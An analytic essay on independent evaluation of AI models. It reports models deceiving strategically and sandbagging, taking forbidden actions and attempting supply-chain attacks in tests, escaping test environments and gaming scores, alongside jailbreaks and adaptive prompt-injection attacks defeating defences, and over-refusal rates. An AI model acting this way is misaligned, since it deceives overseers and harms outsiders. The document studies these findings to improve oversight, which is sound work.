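In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), Tamar Oostrom measured how sponsorship affects the results of drug trials. Industry and academic trials may test different drugs on different patients, so comparing them is usually misleading. Oostrom instead compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. A drug appeared about 36% (0.15 standard deviations) more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial.

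Differences in trial design explained little of this. Much of it arose because manufacturers were less likely to publish trials in which their drug did badly. The effect shrank after rules began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. An honestly run trial can thus contribute to a biased literature, as in the models of selective sharing. The smaller effect after registration suggests that registering outside tests of AI models would help too, even if the developer still paid for them.

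### Genuine and assigned dissent

Experiments on small groups suggest that a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against the group's preferred option whether or not she believes the argument, is a poor substitute for a person who really disagrees. Many organisations use devil's advocates. Instead of bringing in outsiders, a developer could do the same by telling some of its own staff to argue that the model is unsafe.

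*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. The researchers also asked some groups of each kind to use a devil's advocate. They measured whether each group looked mainly for information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made groups less confident and so gave them more reason to look for contrary evidence.

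Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared genuine and assigned dissent in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups that faced a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups that faced an assigned one. In another experiment published that year, the researchers found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. Listeners may discount a critic who is playing a part, and may feel afterwards that they have considered the objections.

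These studies used short tasks with no lasting consequences, and they mostly measured how people searched for information and thought, not whether their final decisions were right. Assigned dissent also has some value. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice alone. A company that cannot find a genuine dissenter should probably still assign someone to dissent.

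How much a dissenter's sincerity matters depends on the task. An internal red-teamer who gets a model to give instructions for a cyber-attack has found a real flaw, whatever she believes about the model's safety, and her colleagues can reproduce the result themselves. Assigned dissent is more likely to fail when the team has to judge whether its tests are any good or whether a risk is low enough to accept, because it is easy to ignore a colleague who has to argue for delay when everyone expects her to vote for release.

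Being an outsider is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine dissent. Some employees of AI companies sincerely think their employer is moving too fast, though saying so may put their careers at risk. An outside evaluator who agrees with the developer about everything important is much like a devil's advocate. To get the benefit that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found, a developer needs to learn what critics believe before hiring them and choose some who disagree with it. Team B, the 1976 panel on Soviet aims, shows the danger of choosing only critics who disagree.

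### Honest teams with different answers

Even evaluators with no stake in the outcome can reach different conclusions. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for players with dark skin ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for players with light skin, with a median of 1.31. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs readily explained the spread.

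The teams made different but defensible choices about how to analyse the data, such as whether to account for a player's position or league. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2021) later argued that much of the disagreement arose because the question was vague and the teams had in effect answered different questions. Either explanation should worry people who commission AI evaluations, and "Is this model safe to release?" is much vaguer than the question about red cards.

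A disagreement between a developer and an outside evaluator doesn't by itself show that either is biased, because they may have chosen different prompts, tools or scoring methods. Someone who had hired one of the 29 teams at random would have had a 31% chance of being told there was no significant effect. A company that could read all 29 analyses before choosing which to publish could report whichever answer it preferred, and the published analysis would still be honest. If several evaluators stated their methods in advance, readers could see that kind of choice and how much the answer depends on the method.

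### What carries over to AI evaluation

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. AI evaluation resembles auditing in Gujarat before the reform in these respects, so the causal evidence supports taking these decisions away from developers. The improvement would probably be smaller than 80%, because there is no sign that AI evaluators make up results as the Gujarat auditors often did.

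The largest difference from AI evaluation is that someone else can measure the true level of pollution. The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, so the researchers knew which auditors were wrong and could base their pay on accuracy. Parts of AI evaluation could be checked this way. A second group with the same access could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, and a regulator could cut her pay if the results did not match. Nobody can do this for an estimate of the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, because even if no catastrophe follows, the estimate may have been too low.

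Paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm if the checkers share the developer's bias. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 40% of the time with good elicitation, but both the developer and the checkers use weak methods and measure 25%. An evaluator who correctly reported 40% would appear to be off by 15 percentage points, while one who used the same weak methods would get the full bonus. This danger was small in Gujarat because the auditors and the colleges measured the same smoke and water by a standard procedure. For AI models, a regulator would have to investigate large disagreements before penalising anyone.

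One way to deal with the missing true value is to create one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could ask a developer to train a hidden flaw into a copy of its model, and see which evaluators found it. This would measure their skill and their willingness to report bad news. It would be a weaker measure of their ability to find flaws that nobody had thought of planting, which are the kind a shared bias is most likely to hide.

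Random assignment would not remove assumptions that an evaluator picked up from the developer's briefing. The allegiance experiments suggest letting evaluators form a first judgement from the raw evidence before they read the developer's analysis. No experiment has tested this on evaluators of AI systems, but a regulator could do so at low cost by randomising which evaluators see the developer's analysis first and comparing their conclusions.

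Truthful reports are also not enough to change a developer's conduct. The plants in Gujarat that reduced their pollution were those that the regulator was likely to punish, and it could cut off their electricity. Most outside findings about AI models are not backed by any such threat, which may help explain why the Belfer Center found so few documented responses to them. Changing who chooses and pays evaluators would therefore probably improve the information about AI models more than the models themselves, unless somebody with power over the developer acted on the reports.

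AI evaluators are also harder to reassign than pollution auditors. A certified auditor can walk into an unfamiliar textile plant and take a sample within a day, but an evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues expect that complex settings with high start-up costs, such as financial auditing, may need assignments longer than a year. Short and colleagues' finding about repeat visits suggests, however, that the evaluator who knows a developer best may also report the fewest problems. A regulator could keep a team for several releases but replace some of its members each time, so that every evaluation includes someone new to the developer's work.

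## What outside tests of AI models have found

The researchers in Gujarat could tell which auditors were wrong because a second team measured the same smoke. Nobody appears to have checked AI evaluators that way, so the evidence comes from individual published tests by outsiders. In each case it matters whether the developer already knew what the outsiders reported, and whether it then did anything differently.

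### Apollo Research and an early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception. Anthropic described the results in the model's system card. In most of its scenarios, Apollo instructed the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and in some of them deceiving people would help the model succeed.

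Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. Apollo thought the snapshot was too weak to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Fortune (2025) reported this advice in its coverage of the launch.

Anthropic wrote in the card that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen, so by its account Apollo found little that the safety team had missed. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. System prompts are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Its staff found they had accidentally left out the only training dataset containing such harmful prompts. Anthropic reported that after they restored it and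 made several other changes, the model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

This account comes only from Anthropic. If it is right, Apollo mostly confirmed a problem that was already known, and Anthropic would probably have fixed it anyway.

Apollo may have added more by how it described the problem. Anthropic concluded in its summary that no snapshot showed significant signs of "systematic deception" or of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Apollo found that the same model line deceived at record rates and could sandbag when it had information that a high score would get it withdrawn. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic was looking for a persistent hidden goal, while Apollo's scenarios gave the model a goal. But someone who read only Anthropic's summary would have been much more reassured.

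Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model when it wrote the card. It inferred from its own tests of similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. This is weaker evidence than a retest by Apollo, partly because a glaring fault can hide subtler ones, which Apollo could have looked for only in a repaired model. Apollo may have done more work later, since the contents page of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report lists an appendix on an Apollo evaluation.

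### Two developers test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which tested four OpenAI models alongside two of Anthropic's. An automated agent built on Claude held long simulated conversations with each model. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

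OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did as well as Anthropic's models or better, though it refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, and simply asking directly was usually enough. VentureBeat, summarising both companies' reports, wrote that both companies had found reasoning models resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 open to misuse.

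Changes in either company's models are hard to attribute to the exchange. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its parallel report that GPT-5 had since improved substantially on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. OpenAI launched GPT-5 within about two months of the tests, so most of that improvement probably came from work already under way. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had helped Anthropic learn about limitations in its own models.

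Anthropic seems to have changed its view of one of its own models. In May it had reported "no serious sycophancy" in Claude Opus 4, after tests that included simulated users with delusions. In August, Bowman and colleagues reported that all the models sometimes encouraged apparently delusional beliefs, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 especially often. Anthropic still used its own methods, but it could now compare its models with another company's. In May it had compared Claude Opus 4 only with earlier Claude models, so a fault common to all of them would have looked normal.

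The exchange has clear limits as a test of outside review. The models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the results. Anthropic's team used the ordinary developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed, and could not run tests that required the models' private reasoning. Bowman and colleagues avoided precise comparisons for these reasons. The two companies also share an incentive to release models, which swapping tests does not change.

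### Repeated government tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested OpenAI's safeguards continuously, not just shortly before a launch. In May 2025 it began trying to get past the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of the models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance.

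According to LLMBase, a secondary source, AISI identified more than a dozen vulnerabilities between May and August. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, stricter policy enforcement, and further training of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers. CyberScoop reported that researchers in the same round of government testing found a way to take over another user's agent, and that it worked half the time.

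Anthropic let AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluate several versions of its safeguards, and credited them with key findings that helped it strengthen its protections. NIST, the American standards agency, said both companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of the work.

These cases are much better evidence of changed conduct than Apollo's test, because the companies linked specific fixes to what outsiders had found. However, the companies and governments all benefit from reporting successful cooperation, and none of these accounts compares the outsiders' findings with what the developers' own teams had already found. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI attributes part of its success to unusual access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

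The repairs did not make later models secure. About a year after the biological testing began, AISI's experts tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing safeguards that works across many requests. OpenAI acknowledged in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries it had supplied. This was a different danger in a newer model, so it doesn't show that the earlier repairs had failed. But outside testers who find many flaws don't necessarily change how the developer builds its safeguards.

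Outsiders can also correct a developer's tests before it relies on them. OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine how it had retrained gpt-oss for harmful uses, and it changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations. It recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others. This is close to what Longino meant by uptake, and few of the other cases have a similar record.

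### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI also tests whether models break rules to complete a task. On 21 July 2026 it reported that every model in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat by taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

The following week AISI found, without looking for it, that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of such action, some of it against real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other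 people's programs depend on.

OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of the company's own tests two weeks earlier. A developer and a government evaluator had therefore both trusted test environments that were not secure, and outside testing is supposed to expose shared assumptions like this one.

AISI then tested for supply-chain attacks deliberately, this time in a full simulation. On 28 September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out these unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

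OpenAI had reached the opposite ranking. It called Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra had received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour when OpenAI simulated its own coding tasks. A post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. However, it adds that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

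Both results can be right, because OpenAI simulated ordinary work and AISI simulated a strong temptation. Which model is safer then depends on how often real work resembles AISI's scenario. Let s be the share of tasks that do, and suppose each model misbehaves at AISI's rate on those and at OpenAI's rate on the rest. The two models then do equally badly when

0.292s + 0.00063(1 − s) = 0.063s + 0.00135(1 − s)

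which gives s of about 0.003. Below three tasks in a thousand Astra is safer, and above that Sol is. The sum is crude, since it counts a completed attack and a lesser flagged action as equally bad and ignores the classifiers that AISI had switched off. A completed attack would usually do more harm, so if harm is what matters, the threshold should be lower still. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended on an assumption about where people would use the model, and AISI's test made that assumption visible.

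The finding probably did not completely surprise OpenAI, which knew after the Hugging Face break-in that its agents could attack outsiders, but the comparison with Sol was new. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in response. AISI published its findings 25 days after the release, and the system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no revision prompted by the findings. But AISI had tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have seen some of the results before launch.

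### Defences tested by people who wanted to break them

The largest published gap between insiders' and outsiders' figures concerns defences, not whole models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published methods of protecting language models from misuse or from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

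The gap is clearest for MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist hidden instructions. The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% success rate for attackers, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same kind of test. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, two other defences, which add emphasis or markers to the prompt, let through as few as 1% of attacks from a standard fixed set but over 95% of adaptive attacks. Even the detection filter that was hardest to beat failed 71% of the time.

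For the most part, these attackers had not built the defences they tested, but they also used much stronger methods than the developers had. Many developers had tried a fixed list of known attacks, or general-purpose automated ones with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, adjusted it to the defence's design, and used a lot of computing power. An insider who did the same would presumably have found the same weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to attack their own defences, because the designer of a defence is often best placed to see where it will fail.

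The study doesn't prove that outsiders are better at finding flaws. Its attackers were not complete outsiders, since many of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, one of the filters was Google's, and one attacker had written about one of the prompt defences. Motive more likely explains the result. Someone who publishes a defence gets credit when it appears to work, so she has little reason to spend another month trying to break it. Someone else can then earn credit by breaking it, which is the kind of opening Kitcher's prize-seekers look for.

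Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search broke the defences 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, broke them every time. That doesn't mean the typical participant was better than the automated search. If each of 500 people independently had only a 1% chance of breaking a defence, somebody would break it with probability

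1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

Public contests are good at showing that a safeguard can fail, because only one of the many participants has to break it. They are less informative about how often it would fail against an ordinary attacker, and a contest open to anyone can't safely include the most dangerous subjects.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer's own robustness score. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks from its automated attacker, up from 96.23% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tried 500 times would have a 65% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learned from each failure could do better. OpenAI had also trained Astra against similar attacks. In the study, training defences against known attacks often gave them poor protection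 against new ones, so a high score against the company's own attacker is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI also brought in Gray Swan to test further for the same weakness.

Direct comparisons between developers' and outside evaluators' results are rare for complete models. In one of the few, OpenAI and SecureBio obtained nearly the same virology scores for Astra.

### What short tests miss

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. To see what the shortage of time costs, suppose an evaluator works through a model at a steady rate and would find a particular flaw with probability 0.8 in 20 business days, the period that AEF-1 treats as often necessary. In four days, she would find it with probability

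1 − 0.2^(4/20) = 0.28

If the tester spends the first two days setting up, she has 18 productive days in the long test and two in the short one, and her chance of finding the flaw in the short test falls to 0.16. Even without set-up time, if the chance of a flaw was 50% beforehand, a clean report lowers it to 17% after 20 days but only to 42% after four. The real rate of discovery is unknown and surely not steady, but a clean result from a short test should probably change a reader's mind very little.

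The AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that its quickest tests have low accuracy, and that it has low confidence that they capture the most a model can do.

Test results depend on computing budget as well as staff time. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which AISI let models use ten times as much text while attacking a simulated network. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget AISI tried, so an evaluator who stopped earlier would have underestimated what the models could do.

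Short tests also allow few repetitions. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion in two of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate is 20%, ten attempts will all fail about one time in nine, and a reader could easily mistake that for proof that the model can't complete the intrusion.

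Haste can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited the scoring in some of its successes, and removing those cut the estimate to about six hours. An evaluator with three days might not have had time for that review.

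More time alone will not fix a test that the model recognises. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by making it appear that high scores could lead to its withdrawal. The model still answered correctly, but 52% of the reasoning samples Apollo read contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison condition. It may have answered correctly because of that suspicion, which Apollo could not have detected without access to the model's reasoning.

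### Which findings become public

These cases are a selected sample, for more than one reason. Researchers get more attention for breaking a defence than for failing to, and institutes like to announce what they caught. Suppose outsiders run 100 tests and find something serious in 20. If they publish half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, readers will see 18 reports, 10 of which (56%) contain a serious finding, although the true share is 20%.

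Developers have the opposite incentive, to keep damaging results private, and some can act on it. OpenAI, for instance, reviews and approves its assessors' publications in advance, for confidentiality and accuracy. The public learned of Apollo's advice because Anthropic included it in a system card, and Fortune noted at the time that Google and OpenAI had both been criticized for late or missing cards. A damaging result about a model with no card might never have come out. Because some incentives favor publishing serious findings and others favor withholding them, we can't tell from the published cases how often outside tests find something serious, only that they sometimes do.

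Even a complete record of outside tests wouldn't show what the developer's team would have found on its own. Anthropic had probably noticed the deception before it heard from Apollo. OpenAI's engineers, or a user, might have discovered the vulnerabilities AISI found within another month. The value of an outside test is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and so far nobody has tried to measure that.

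### A comparison that could settle the question

An easy first step would be for both sides to submit sealed lists of the flaws they found to a neutral body, such as a regulator. The developer's team would submit its dated list before the outsiders reported their findings. The body would then open both lists together and record whether each flaw was found by the developer, the outsiders, or both. This would let it check any claim that the two sets of findings "largely mirrored" each other. To stop a team from claiming credit for vague warnings, the body would accept only entries specific enough for someone else to reproduce.

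The overlap between the lists would also help estimate how many flaws both sides had missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the developer finds n₁ flaws, the outsiders find n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁n₂/m

Suppose the developer finds 30 flaws, the outsiders find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 50, of which the two teams have found 38, leaving 12 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two teams find flaws independently. If both use the same methods, more flaws will appear on both lists. With 18 in common, the estimated total drops to about 33, of which they have found 32, so almost none seem to remain. Teams with the same blind spots would therefore underestimate how many flaws they had missed.

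Planted flaws avoid that problem because the organisers know how many there are. AISI has already used an auditing game, in which some people hide a problem in a model and others look for it, to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging. To compare outsiders with insiders, a neutral team would train known flaws into copies of a model and let the developer's staff search first. It would then randomly assign each copy to either outsiders or a second internal team, with the same access and hours. Without the second internal team, any apparent benefit of using outsiders might come only from the extra testing.

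Such an experiment would need about 140 planted flaws to distinguish an independent second team from one highly correlated with the developer's. This assumes the rates in the earlier example, where the developer's team missed 30% of flaws, and the second team caught 70% of those if it was independent but only 28% if it was highly correlated. The usual 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 21 missed flaws in each group. If the outsiders caught only 40% of the missed flaws, the organisers would need to plant more than 1,600. No single release could supply that many, so developers would have to pool results over several models.

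Judgements about behaviour, such as that one model is "better aligned" than another, need a different test because they don't concern a flaw that someone can plant. Both sides could seal predictions before a test. Before AISI ran its simulation, for example, OpenAI's team could have written down how often it expected Astra to attack, and whether it expected more or fewer attacks than from Sol. A single wrong prediction would be weak evidence of bias, but a shared bias would show up over many tests. If a team's errors vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average error over 16 independent tests has a standard error of 2.5 points, small enough to reveal a consistent 10-point lean towards predicting safer behaviour than the tests find.

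Outside evaluators should have to seal their predictions too, because they might be as biased as the developer in the opposite direction or, more awkwardly, in the same direction.

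## What outside reviews of developers' risk judgements have found

A developer can run its tests properly and still draw conclusions that are too reassuring, so some outsiders review its reasoning as well as its models. The most informative case so far is METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026, because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately.

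### What Anthropic claimed in August

Anthropic worries that AI systems will do more and more of the research that improves AI, so that each new model arrives sooner than the last and leaves less time to check it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets an early-warning threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thinks is not close. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings two years' worth of ordinary progress. This route also requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration looks likely.

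Doubling the pace is harder than doubling each researcher's output. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), its main claim about automated research was that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because its models now scored near the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests could no longer show how far the models had improved, so the rating depended more on judgement.

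Anthropic had been less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was a factor just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR later calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

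The public statement was therefore defensible but misleading. If the estimate is 1.97 and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure exceeds two. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" would be unlikely to guess that the company thought the odds were close to even. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

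Anthropic's next published figures were even less alarming. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 briefly before its release on 22 September, and Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that model's system card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this figure as evidence that METR's later result should have surprised nobody. But a reader who saw only "at least 1.5" could still have believed that the threshold was some way off.

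### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and Anthropic's internal surveys and forecasts. They also held about 15 interviews. SecureBio, by comparison, had four days with GPT-6 Astra.

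METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models go into the comparison and how one reads them.

| Models and method | Speed-up |
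|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Toby Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between the first two figures to the unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, there were three recent ones, whose training runs ended between July and October. Outsiders without inside access could not have included them. Mowshowitz thinks that someone with only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

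In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains the philosopher Ord's point that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the last year. If 5 of those 19 came from one unusually large run, the underlying pace has risen only to 14, or 1.4 times the earlier pace.

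METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. That answers part of Ord's objection but perhaps not all, because a company's computing power can grow steadily while the amount it gives its models rises in jumps. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

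The lower figure for all developers' models has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, so some of the apparent speed-up was catching up. Or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may overstate progress on other tasks.

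Taking all this into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff did not entirely agree, though most of those on the project accepted the central figure.

### How much of it was AI

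METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic had written much the same in August. Rodriguez said that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long.

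Some of the evidence that METR could publish is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave these answers little weight because people had replied without much thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The interviews were more specific, with one researcher crediting promising discoveries to people being able to give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although they described early signs of this.

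The 80% figure also affects whether Anthropic had met its threshold. The policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose the pace is r times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1 + 0.2(r − 1), so AI has multiplied it by

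r/[1 + 0.2(r − 1)]

With r at 1.9, this is only 1.6. It reaches two when r is about 2.7, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. A strict reader of the policy could therefore accept all of METR's published numbers and still conclude that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by October. A looser reader would compare 1.9 directly with two and conclude that Anthropic was roughly at the threshold. But the strict reading would leave little purpose for the separate requirement that AI cause a substantial part of the doubling.

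### Low risk and a doubtful threshold

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of acceleration and a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it judged whether Anthropic had been right in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

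These conclusions are compatible because the threshold measures the speed of research, and a company could double its speed while people still direct all the important work. The threshold is also meant as an early warning, so it should be crossed before catastrophe becomes likely, while people still have time to act.

"Plausible" is a weak word, however. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. So METR did not find that Anthropic had clearly violated its own rule. The two organisations interpreted nearly the same evidence in nearly the same way, and differed mainly over whether the public should have learned how close the judgement was.

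Both organisations consider the risk from the July models low, and a reader can reasonably accept that. But their disagreement matters in practice because the threshold determines when Anthropic should prepare for more dangerous models. Suppose preparations take six months and the pace of research doubles again over the next year. A company that waits until it is certain of the first doubling will have protections designed for slower research than it is doing.

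### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to the opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could not publish the forecasts for future models that it had seen, or much of its reasoning about what might slow progress.

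That last omission is serious because outsiders cannot examine the part of the argument that matters most for judging whether research will keep speeding up. METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop the acceleration within twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times as more information arrived and was not confident in the conclusion.

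Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, explained further in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

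The safety argument for the redactions is a good one, because if fast AI research is dangerous, explaining how to do it is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and McCandlish gave both reasons together, so outsiders can't tell how much would have been redacted for either reason alone. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report. A regulator or a small group of vetted reviewers could serve the same purpose without revealing the methods to rivals.

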